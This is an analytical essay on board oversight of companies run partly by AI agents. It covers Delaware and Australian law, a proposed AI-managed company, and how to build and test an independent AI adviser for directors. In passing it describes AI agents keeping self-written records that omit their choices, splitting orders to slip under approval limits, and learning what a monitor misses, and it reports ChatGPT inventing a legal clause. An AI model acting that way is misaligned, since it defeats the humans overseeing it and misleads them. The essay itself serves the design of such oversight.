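Section 220(d) gives each director of a Delaware company the right to examine its books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. A director can use this right without the rest of the board. If management refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper.

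But Section 220(d) was written for people who ask to see particular files. It doesn't specify whether a director can have software read the records continuously, or whether "books and records" include every log that an AI agent produces. It also doesn't mention agents, although the rule for shareholders expressly lets them inspect through an attorney or other agent. A court might well let a director use an adviser, but a lawsuit is a slow way to get access to the records of a company that makes thousands of decisions a week. The section is more useful as a threat that helps directors negotiate access in advance.

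### Oversight liability

Directors can also be liable for failing to monitor the company. The rule is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Under later decisions, directors breach their duty if they make no effort to set up a system that reports important risks to them, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Either breach requires bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. The SolarWinds directors won their case for this reason, even though their committee had said nothing about cybersecurity.

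In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell proceed with a claim that the board had failed to set up a reporting system. Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, management had received repeated positive tests for the bacteria, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. An adviser with access to the laboratory results could have told the directors about the tests, and having such an adviser would help a board show that it had tried to set up a reporting system.

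The same adviser makes it easier to accuse directors of ignoring warnings. At the rates in the earlier example, it would produce more than 2,000 warnings a year, of which only 64 would be real. If the board deals properly with 60 of those, shareholders can sue over the other four and show the court a dated warning for each. The 2,000 false alarms would explain why a reasonable director missed the four real warnings, but a judge who already knows which warning preceded the disaster may find that hard to keep in mind.

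### Why a board might prefer not to know

Delaware companies can put a clause in their charters that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large ones have done so. The clause can't cover bad faith. Directors who never learned of a problem were at worst careless, so they usually pay nothing, but directors who ignored a warning may face a claim that the clause doesn't block.

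This could set directors' interests against those of shareholders. To use invented numbers, suppose a company without an adviser has a 2% chance of a disaster each year, and shareholders who sue after a disaster have a 2% chance of proving bad faith. An adviser cuts the chance of a disaster to 1%, but its written warnings raise the chance of proving bad faith to 20%.

| Invented figures, per year | No adviser | With an adviser |
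|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of proving bad faith after a disaster | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that directors are liable | 0.04% | 0.2% |

With the AI adviser, the company is much safer, but its directors are five times as likely to be liable. Their risk of liability is small either way, and they also care about their reputations, which suffer in any disaster. Still, a lawyer advising the directors personally could reasonably tell them to be wary of the AI adviser.

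Directors who deliberately avoid information take a legal risk, because the avoidance may itself be evidence of bad faith. Minutes showing that they rejected an AI adviser because they feared its warnings would be very useful to shareholders suing the board. The board would be in a much better position if it had rejected the adviser over cost or false alarms.

### What ASIC v Bekier decided

A March 2026 Australian judgment shows how much directors' knowledge can matter. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, sued executives and directors of the casino operator Star Entertainment over its handling of money-laundering and criminal risks. ASIC reports that the Federal Court found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had breached their duties. The court dismissed the case against seven former non-executive directors. It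 later disqualified Bekier and Martin and ordered them to pay penalties.

The directors escaped liability because they would not have known of the two executives' missteps, according to the news agency AAP. Justice Michael Lee still criticised them for not pressing management about whether it was running the casino ethically and lawfully. If an adviser had shown them the same risks, this defence would have been harder to make. But the directors might also have acted, and then there might have been no case to answer.

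According to *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), Justice Lee's remarks about AI arose from the length of the board packs, which he compared to "an electronic publishing project". He accepted that directors use AI to get through their papers, but he objected to the "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries without any agreed policy (quoted in Neely, 2026, *AI in the boardroom*). The law firm Ashurst reads the judgment as requiring any use of AI to be transparent and to follow a formal policy.

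That reading is sensible advice but probably overstates the judgment's legal force. Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *The role of AI in corporate governance*, call it the first Australian case to consider the use of AI in a board setting. But the case was about money laundering, and only a few of the judgment's 1,959 paragraphs (by Shadow AI Watch's count) discuss AI. These remarks show how a court may think about the subject, but they don't make any director liable for using a summary tool. Neely wrongly describes the case as a finding against a casino board, when the board's non-executive directors won.

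Australian law also protects directors who rely on advice. Under section 189 of the Corporations Act, courts presume that reliance on an employee or a professional adviser is reasonable, but only if the director has independently assessed the advice. A director who reads only an AI's summary of a report has not assessed the report. An AI adviser that links each finding to an invoice or contract would make that assessment easier.

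### Three shareholders and ChatGPT

The second Australian judgment concerns a much smaller company, Lanmar, which had three equal shareholders. Two of them, Drebber and O'Connor, wanted to remove the third, Landes, and asked ChatGPT how to do it. Neely, who calls the case *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, writes that ChatGPT treated Landes as an underperforming employee and cited a clause in the company's constitution that did not exist. Landes replied in writing that he was a director, not an employee, but they went ahead.

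On 10 July 2026 the New South Wales Supreme Court found that they had oppressed him, which section 232 of the Corporations Act forbids (Cole and Cooper, *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*). Justice Ashley Black wrote that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian company law. He explained that ChatGPT had wrongly treated the matter as one of employment law, and that the pair had not taken legal advice (Australasian Lawyer, *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*).

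The court held the pair liable for how they treated Landes, not for consulting ChatGPT, and they would probably have lost if a human adviser had given them the same plan. The case is useful as a warning about questions that start from a false premise. Reading the company's constitution would have exposed the invented clause. But checking every citation would not have revealed that employment law was the wrong area of law, and the pair had no reason to ask about oppression if they had never heard of it. A board's AI adviser could make the same kind of mistake when a director asks how to remove an executive, so such decisions still need a lawyer.

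### Will courts expect boards to use AI?

The fear of liability could eventually push boards to use AI advisers. Jørgensen expects the standard of diligence to rise as better tools become available, as do Larcker and colleagues. There is a precedent outside company law. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings broadcast by radio. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) an American appeals court held the owners responsible for not having working sets, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

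*Bekier* offers the start of a similar argument for boards. According to the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, the court said that directors must "control the information they receive" and bring an enquiring mind to it. Law Society Journal adds that boards can rely on management only until there are obvious warning signs, when they must ask harder questions. An AI adviser could help them spot those signs.

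This pressure is likely to be stronger in Australia than in Delaware. Australian directors must show the care and diligence of a reasonable person, and what is reasonable can change with technology. A Delaware board that relied on competent auditors and ordinary reports would rarely be acting in bad faith just because it lacked an AI. A radio was also a simpler case because it reliably received the forecast, while current models still fall short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff. A court would have more reason to expect a board to check invoices with AI than to follow an AI's view of an acquisition.

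### Who can demand the prompts?

In a lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, including emails and conversations with an AI. A director's prompts can reveal more than the AI's answers. A prompt such as "Could this rebate be fraud?" shows what the director suspected and when, which may help a director who then investigated but hurt one who did nothing.

Shareholders may be able to see an AI adviser's report without suing first. In Delaware, those with a proper purpose can inspect board minutes and the materials directors received for their decisions, which would probably include an adviser's report in the board pack. Shareholders often use this right to prepare a claim.

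Confidential discussions with a lawyer about legal advice are normally privileged, meaning that the other side can't demand them, but a chatbot isn't a lawyer. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, even though he had later given them to his lawyers. A board may have a better claim to privilege if its lawyers direct the adviser's work on a particular legal question. Routine monitoring of invoices is ordinary business, and sending copies of the records to a lawyer wouldn't make them privileged.

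Using a personal account adds to a director's risk and doesn't hide the material from a court. Neely reports that the AI-drafted plan in the Lanmar case had passed between private accounts and still ended up before the court. A company can't preserve or search an account it doesn't control, so a director may have to hand over a private account full of unrelated material. Deleting the conversations once a lawsuit is likely could amount to destroying evidence.

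Neely's test for good minutes is whether a stranger could tell the AI's analysis from the directors' own reasoning. If the adviser flags the retailer's unearned rebate, the minutes could record that the directors read the supplier's contract and why they agreed or disagreed with the adviser. This would also reduce the danger from false alarms, because a short written reason for dismissing a warning is good evidence that the directors considered it.

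### Delaware's proposed AI company

Existing law assumes that humans manage a company, or at least could. Delaware officials want to test a new kind of company managed by an AI agent. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's annual report (2025) describes early work on a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state exempts participants from some rules. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that a state committee proposed legislation in June 2026.

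The draft bill calls the new entity an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AI agent manages it, and it has a single owner, the "member", instead of a group of shareholders and a board. The member must keep the AIC adequately funded and owes it duties of loyalty and care. During the trial, only organisations can apply to be members, so a company would oversee the AIC. If that company is a corporation, its directors would be in much the same position as a board overseeing AI managers.

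The member must name a human representative, but the draft doesn't specifically require this person to monitor the agent. Although one AIC can't own another, the draft doesn't clearly prevent an AI agent from running the company that owns the AIC. Nay argued in 2023 that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI from operating a company without a human in charge (cited in Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026).

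Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose who its member is, that the trial is temporary, that Delaware does not endorse it and that the member has protection from liability. The member would have to report adverse events to the state, show that it can shut the agent down, and keep records, including everything the agent receives or produces, for two years after the trial. The public would see much less, because the draft exempts records submitted to the state from freedom-of-information requests.

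On 26 October 2026 James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor in a letter for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. His question about industry involvement is fair. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* reports that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, set out the proposal in an article with John Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai. Under the draft, her office would administer the trial.

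Supporters argued in TechSpot that a legal identity makes an AI more accountable, because its actions can be traced and injured people have someone to sue. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the member's protection too generous. Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill in Delaware's legislature by 19 November. Spotlight Delaware expects that to happen in 2027, and the bill would need three-fifths of each house to pass.

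### What the human overseer could check

The draft gives the member several ways to look at the AI's work, but almost all of them depend on records that the AI's own company keeps.

| What the draft provides | Its limit as a check on the agent |
|---|---|
| The member may see any record the AIC maintains | The agent runs the company that maintains the records |
| The agent must document every action in a signed record | The agent writes the record and need not explain its reasons or note what it chose not to do |
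| The operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training | A summary doesn't test how the agent behaves |
| The member must be able to shut the agent down | The member first has to learn that something is wrong |
| State officials may inspect the member's records | They would be reading much the same records |

The draft requires no outside audit and no evidence directly from banks, customers or suppliers. Nothing forbids the member from getting such evidence or using its own AI adviser, but the member has to think of it and pay for it. The draft expressly lets a former member use an agent to inspect records but doesn't address whether the current member may do so. General legal principles would probably settle that question.

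The rules on knowledge also give the member limited reason to check what the agent is doing. The draft presumes that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact the agent holds or could work out, but it doesn't presume this of the member. A member is liable for using the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or for allowing business that it knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. If the agent causes harm through ordinary carelessness within that purpose, an adequately funded AIC would normally pay instead of the member. The member's duty of care adds little incentive to check, because only the member can sue on the AIC's behalf, and it is unlikely to sue itself.

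The member has the most reason to check the AIC's funding for itself. Part of the member's protection applies only if the AIC was adequately funded when the harm occurred, which includes having a minimum amount of cash. If the agent's accounts overstate the cash, the member could lose that protection without knowing it. A careful member would therefore ask the bank for the balance, though the draft doesn't require this.

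## How would an adviser have to be set up to be independent?

In the 1970s, critics of American companies proposed giving boards their own staff, after scandals in which directors learned far too late what management was doing. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader wanted federal law to give the boards of giant companies a separate staff, and to bar each company's officers, employees and suppliers from its board. A board-side AI adviser is much the same proposal, except that AI would do the staff's analysis for less money, so it helps to know why so few boards ever got human staff of their own.

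### Why boards rarely have their own staff

DeMott (1977), in *Reweaving the Corporate Veil*, warned that managers might strongly resent a board's staff, and that the staff would inevitably repeat some of management's work. Melvin Eisenberg, the law professor whose 1976 book shaped the modern American board, rejected the idea of giving boards a staff because he thought it would create an inefficient adversary relationship with management. The worry had some basis in experience, since government-appointed directors of the Union Pacific Railroad in the nineteenth century complained that the other directors treated them "as spies and antagonists".

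Eisenberg preferred to strengthen the outside auditors. The board would hire and dismiss them, and the auditors, not management, would choose the company's accounting principles. DeMott pointed out that this wouldn't reveal anything management hid from the auditors or misrepresented to them. She also noted that ignorance of an illegal act could be a good defence for directors in a shareholder lawsuit.

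Eisenberg's kind of board, which Gilson and Gordon (2019) call Board 2.0 in *Board 3.0*, consists of part-time independent directors who monitor management. It replaced boards made up largely of executives and the chief executive's associates. Chief executives came to accept independent directors partly because Delaware's courts were readier to let an independent board fight off a hostile takeover or dismiss a shareholder lawsuit. Neither benefit requires directors to know much about the business, which may be one reason management accepted the directors without offering them analysts.

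Board 2.0 handles specialised subjects by having a committee review an outside expert's work, such as an auditor's. It has no such expert for strategy or daily operations. Gilson and Gordon argue that directors therefore judge management largely by the share price, their main source of information about the company that doesn't come from management. Some companies also have far more employees per director than they once did. In the mid-1970s J.P. Morgan had 24 directors and fewer than 10,000 employees, or about 400 per director. By 2017 JPMorgan Chase had about a dozen directors and more than 250,000 employees, or roughly 21,000 per director.

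Most boards still have no day-to-day staff. Davis writes in *Closing the Information Gap* that directors usually rely on the company secretary or the chief lawyer, who works for management. He names three companies that went further, each after a disaster. The insurer AIG appointed separate secretaries for the board and the company after the financial crisis, and BP expanded its board's secretariat after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Nissan announced an office of the board after the fall of its chief, Carlos Ghosn, under whom board meetings had lasted 19 minutes on average. Davis advised Nissan's governance committee, so he isn't a neutral observer of that reform.

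Davis accepts that board staff could be expensive, cause friction with management and end up relying on management's information anyway. AI weakens the objection about expense, since software can repeat a calculation for very little money. Friction is also less of a concern if the managers are AI agents, which are unlikely to resent being checked. But a board's AI can depend on management's information just as easily as its staff can, and it is still useful for directors to be able to say in their legal defence that they didn't know about a problem.

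### Directors with analysts behind them

Private equity firms, which buy companies to sell later at a profit, already give their directors what Nader wanted. Their companies' boards rarely have more than six members. One or two members arranged the purchase, one or two "operators" monitor how management carries out the strategy, and the others are the chief executive and an outsider who knows the industry. An operator sets the agenda, talks often to the chief executive and lower-level managers, and has the firm's analysts examine the company's data.

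Gilson and Gordon, who interviewed people at several such firms, estimate that a firm spends thousands of hours a year monitoring one company. If ten outside directors each spend four hours on each of eight board packs a year, they spend 320 hours in total.

Activist hedge funds sometimes win seats on listed companies' boards for people who can use the fund's research. Davis points out that this leaves the other directors dependent on either management or the activist. Gilson and Gordon add that activists often nominate people from outside the fund, and that not all of them have the analysts to follow a company for years. An AI adviser that belonged to one director or shareholder would create the same imbalance, so the adviser should report to all the non-executive directors at the same time.

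Board 3.0 would bring the private equity arrangement to listed companies. Ordinary independent directors would continue to handle compliance. A few mid-career directors would join a strategy review committee, paid mostly in long-term shares and supported by a "strategic analysis office" inside the company. They would serve limited terms to keep them from growing too close to management. Gilson and Gordon make the model optional because of its cost, and think it suits companies whose business is complex or hard for outsiders to value. A chief executive might propose it, since well-informed directors can defend an unpopular strategy to investors more credibly than directors who have only read the board pack.

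The evidence for Board 3.0 is indirect. Gilson and Gordon infer its value from the overall success of private equity, but private equity directors differ from ordinary ones in several ways besides having analysts. They gain or lose a lot of money with the company, they sometimes meet weekly, and they readily replace chief executives. An AI adviser would provide only the analysis, and directors with little time and little at stake might leave much of it unread.

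### Evidence from pay consultants

For decades, boards have hired consultants to advise them on the chief executive's pay. A consultant wants to keep the client, so if the chief executive can influence who gets the work, the consultant has an incentive to recommend generous pay.

In 2009 America's securities regulator, the SEC, began to require companies to disclose what they paid consultants who advised on pay and also sold them other services. Companies did not have to disclose fees for consultants who advised only on pay. Jenny Chu, Jonathan Faasse and Raghavendra Rau used the change to study more than 1,000 American companies from 2006 to 2012. They compared each group of companies with similar companies that had made a different choice. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Compensation consultants lead to higher CEO pay* (2014) summarises an early version of their results, as does Guerdon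 Associates (2015), itself a pay consultancy.

| Companies | Compared with | Chief executive's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hired a pay consultant for the first time | Similar companies that did not | 7.5% higher |
| Switched to a specialist after the 2009 rule | Companies that kept a consultant with other services to sell | 9.7% higher |
| Had a consultant who worked only for the board | Companies whose management retained the consultant | 12.9% lower |

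The second result is surprising because these companies had moved to consultants who looked more independent. But many of the specialists had just split off from the large firms. Guerdon Associates reports that they were often the same people as before, that they kept referral arrangements with their old employers, and that management still hired many of them. Switching consultants had removed only the conflict of interest that the rule made visible.

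Cambridge Judge Business School's summary describes the third result as a 13% pay increase at companies where management retained an extra specialist, while Guerdon Associates' summary describes it as a difference between two groups of companies. If it is a difference between groups, the consultant may not have caused it, since a board that insists on its own consultant is probably stricter about pay in general.

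Other research supports this doubt. *Economic Characteristics, Corporate Governance, and the Influence of Compensation Consultants* (Armstrong, Ittner and Larcker, 2012) examined 2,110 companies. Those with pay consultants paid their chief executives more, but the difference was not statistically significant among companies with similar governance. Weak boards may both hire consultants and overpay. This finding mainly weakens the 7.5% figure, which compares companies that hired a consultant with companies that didn't, and is less relevant to who should do the hiring.

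The final version of *Do Compensation Consultants Enable Higher CEO Pay?*, by Chu, Faasse and Rau, is also more cautious. In its account, the 2009 rule sorted companies by their motives. A company with nothing to hide could keep its consultant and publish the fees, while one that used its consultant to justify excessive pay had a reason to switch to a specialist. The article concludes that some consultants with other services to sell are not conflicted, and that some specialists don't protect shareholders.

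An AI adviser's provider can still depend on management even if it has nothing else to sell. For a board choosing an adviser, who can hire and dismiss it matters more than what else the provider sells. Chu and colleagues also found that companies were less likely to replace their consultant the year after the chief executive's pay went up. An AI adviser that management can replace would be under similar pressure, or at least the company would tend to keep the advisers that management liked.

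Like Kamalnath, the Stanford law student Jack Resnick values AI's lack of personal ties. "We can patch an algorithm. We cannot patch a friendship," he writes for ECGI, a corporate governance research network. But anyone who can patch the adviser can also weaken it, so its independence depends on who has permission to change it.

### A specification

The table sets out what an independent adviser would need, along with the weakness that each requirement leaves in place.

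| Requirement | Failure it addresses | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Non-executive directors appoint the adviser, control its budget and alone can dismiss it | Management chooses or keeps an adviser that suits it | Management may influence who becomes a director |
| A different provider from management's, with a separate account | Correlated errors, shared outages and the provider's interest in the agents it sells | Models from different providers still make some of the same mistakes |
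| Read-only access to source systems and tamper-evident logs | The board pack omits or mislabels something | An entry can be false from the start |
| Confirmations directly from banks, customers and suppliers | Management holds every copy of the evidence | Some claims have no outside witness |
| A standing brief to argue against management's largest proposals | Directors hear only one well-prepared case | The adviser objects to good plans as well |
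| Reports that management cannot edit | Management softens or delays bad news | Directors still have to read the reports |

The company pays for the adviser, so management might cut the adviser's budget after an unwelcome finding. The non-executive directors can prevent this by fixing the budget for three years. Gilson and Gordon want the strategy committee's authority set out in its charter and the company's by-laws, and both documents published. The same documents could require the non-executive directors to hold a recorded vote, with reasons, before anyone replaces the adviser or changes its instructions.

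Somebody also has to connect the adviser to the company's systems. In *Time for boards to take control of tech governance* (Financier Worldwide, 2019), Luca Enriques argues that part-time directors can't run such software themselves. He says that management has the time and the knowledge, and that the software used to oversee a company is closely tied to the software used to operate it. He proposes that a board committee supervise the company's choice of products and its contracts with suppliers.

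That may be enough for ordinary software, but it would leave management running the board's adviser. The board needs at least one technician whom management can't reward or dismiss, either on a small staff like BP's secretariat or at an outside firm.

Term limits, which are meant to keep human advisers from growing too close to management, also make sense for an AI adviser. The AI won't form friendships, but the longer it stays, the better management's agents can learn what it overlooks. Changing the model every year or two would make some of that knowledge useless.

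#### Access and logs

The easiest way to give the adviser access to the company's records is to let it log in to the live systems. Management could then see which records the adviser opened, and an executive whose expenses were searched would learn what the board suspected. A technician could instead copy all the records each night to storage that the board controls, and the adviser could search the copy. This costs more and creates a second place from which the records could be stolen, so the copy needs at least as much protection as the original.

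In a tamper-evident log, each entry has a short code, called a hash, which software calculates from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. Suppose the retailer's agents record a supplier's rebate on 3 September as "not yet earned" and later change the entry to "earned". That changes the entry's hash and every hash after it. Management could hide the change by recalculating those hashes, so the software sends the latest hash each evening to someone outside the company, such as the board's lawyer. If a hash the lawyer holds no longer matches the one in the log, somebody has changed an old entry.

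The chain can't expose an entry that was false from the start, or an event that the agent never logged.

#### Arguing and reporting

Telling the adviser to argue against management works best if it writes two separate documents. In the first, it reports what it found, with no instruction to be critical. In the second, it makes the best case against the proposal. Directors can then tell a real warning from an objection the adviser was told to make. The second document is worth having only for large decisions. DeMott cites William Gladstone, a partner at the accounting firm Arthur Young, who thought management was more likely to heed an auditor with a positive attitude than one who always opposed it. Directors would probably tire of constant opposition too.

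Management needs a way to correct the adviser's mistakes. It could attach a reply for the directors to read beside the adviser's report. If the board shares a report with a lender or a regulator, the company may reasonably want to remove trade secrets. The directors could allow narrow redactions, keep a list of them, and set a deadline so that management can't use a long review to delay publication. They should be wary of letting management publish a summary instead, since Wirecard's summary of KPMG's report was much more favourable than the report itself.

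An adviser may consist of several AI agents, one reading the ledger and another the contracts. Each could assume that another had checked the rebate, much as two of Skyfall's agents passed a website update back and forth. The board should therefore make one agent responsible for the complete report and for listing anything no agent checked. It should also name one director to receive urgent warnings, because a warning sent to ten people can go unanswered for a long time.

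### Testing the adviser with planted errors

Enriques doubts that anyone can learn much by examining an AI system's workings after the fact, so he thinks boards can monitor only the process and the outcomes. In a planted-error test, which measures outcomes, someone puts known misstatements into the material the adviser reviews and counts how many it finds.

For the online retailer, an accountant who doesn't report to management could make 60 changes to a copy of last quarter's records, such as counting a rebate early, deleting an invoice or altering the definition of a customer. The accountant gives the list of changes to the audit committee, and the adviser reads the altered copy with its normal instructions. The test must use a copy because false entries in the live ledger would corrupt the real accounts and could reveal the test's contents to management's agents.

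If the adviser finds all 60, its true miss rate may still be above zero, because it could have been lucky. With a miss rate of m, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − m)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when m is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. An adviser with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of finding all 60, so the board can take about 5% as the 95% upper bound on the miss rate.

| Planted errors | Errors missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
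|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |
| 60 | 3 | 12% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

The bound applies only to errors like those in the test. If the 60 changes consist of ten examples each of six kinds, a perfect score puts the bound for any one kind at 26%, which gives little assurance about the kind that worries the board most. The calculation also assumes that the adviser's chances of catching different errors are independent, so a test that alters sixty rebates in exactly the same way is closer to one test than to sixty.

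Planted errors are also likely to be easier to find than the ones that matter. An accountant plants tricks that accountants know, whereas the company may have kept its present agents because the adviser missed the problems in their reports. The board could make the test harder by asking a forensic accountant and a rival AI model to design the errors, and paying a bonus for each one the adviser misses. They could draw on old frauds, for example by including a bank confirmation from an address that management supplied, as at Parmalat.

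The adviser also has to be tested on ordinary records, because a system that flagged everything would find all 60 errors. This part of the test needs a much larger sample. No false alarms in 60 ordinary transactions would give the same 5% bound, which would allow up to 5,000 false alarms a quarter on the 100,000 transactions in the earlier example. No false alarms in 3,000 would lower the bound to 0.1%, or at most 100 a quarter. The accountant would have to investigate each flag before calling it false, since the company's records may contain real mistakes.

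The board would have to repeat the test after each major update to the model, with different errors and without telling management the date.

### Auditors, limits and slower decisions

A board could also spend money on human forensic accountants, who can visit the warehouse, open the boxes, count the lamps and ask a nervous employee a second question. They would probably share fewer of an AI agent's mistakes than another model would. But they can't follow thousands of decisions a week, so they would be most useful for a few surprise visits a year and for checking physical facts that the adviser and management disagree about.

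Eisenberg suggested in the 1970s that boards might have outside auditors assess management's performance as well as its accounts. DeMott observed that he hadn't explored the cost. An AI adviser could reduce the cost by identifying areas for the auditors to examine, provided that the auditors also choose some areas themselves.

Unlike either kind of analyst, limits on what agents may decide reduce a loss even if nobody detects the problem. If the retailer's agents had needed human approval for any order above $20,000, the $2 million stock order would have gone to a human before it reached the supplier. But agents could split a $95,000 order into five orders of $19,000, perhaps only because smaller orders go through faster. So there should also be a monthly limit for each supplier.

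A very low limit would defeat its purpose. If directors receive 40 requests a week and give each one ten minutes, they spend almost seven hours a week on approvals. They would soon start approving requests without reading them.

If an agent overpays 200 refunds a day by $50 each, the company loses $10,000 a day. An adviser that reads the records every night and spots the pattern at once would limit the loss to about $10,000, but if nobody notices until a quarterly review, the company could lose $900,000. Even a nightly check may come too late for a single large payment, so the company could hold payments to new suppliers for 48 hours to give the adviser time to review them.

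Speed is one of the main reasons to use agents, so a board would want to slow only the decisions it can't easily reverse. A company can correct a wrong price the next morning, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudulent supplier.

These measures also make the board less dependent on the adviser's accuracy. A 5% miss rate is alarming if one missed error could ruin the company, but tolerable if no unapproved decision can cost more than $20,000. For most boards, limits are the better first step because they cost little, directors can understand them without technical knowledge, and they work even if nobody reads a report.

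### The cost for a small company

The next table gives a rough budget for the homeware retailer, which has sales of about $40 million a year. All the prices are assumptions, and model fees in particular could be very different.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | Nightly reading of new records and a monthly report | $20,000 |
| Copying and storing records and logs | A separate account that the board controls | $10,000 |
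| Technician | 50 days at $800 | $40,000 |
| Outside confirmations | 200 at $25 | $5,000 |
| Planted-error tests | Two, each taking 50 hours at $150 | $15,000 |
| Forensic accountant | 10 days at $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Directors' extra time | Three directors, four hours a month each at $250 | $36,000 |
| Total | | $146,000 |

That is less than 0.4% of sales. If a serious hidden problem would cost the retailer $2 million, the arrangement would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of such a problem by a little over seven percentage points. About three-quarters of the money goes to people, so cheaper models would save the retailer little.

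Much of this cost stays the same in a smaller business. A company with sales of $1 million might manage with half the budget, or $73,000, but that would be 7.3% of its sales and possibly more than its profit. If the worst hidden problem would cost it $200,000, the adviser would have to prevent one about every three years to be worth the money.

Davis thinks each company should choose a solution of the right size, and suggests that some boards keep outside experts on retainer instead of employing staff. A small company could give one non-executive director a read-only login to its bank account, require approval for large payments, and hire an accountant for two days each quarter. At $1,000 a day, the accountant would cost $8,000 a year. The director could also have a chatbot from a different provider compare the board pack with invoices the accountant had exported. The company would go without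 nightly checks, tamper-evident logs and any measurement of how often the AI is wrong.

The Stockholm café needs even less. Anyone with its bank statement and a key to the storeroom could have found the 3,000 rubber gloves.
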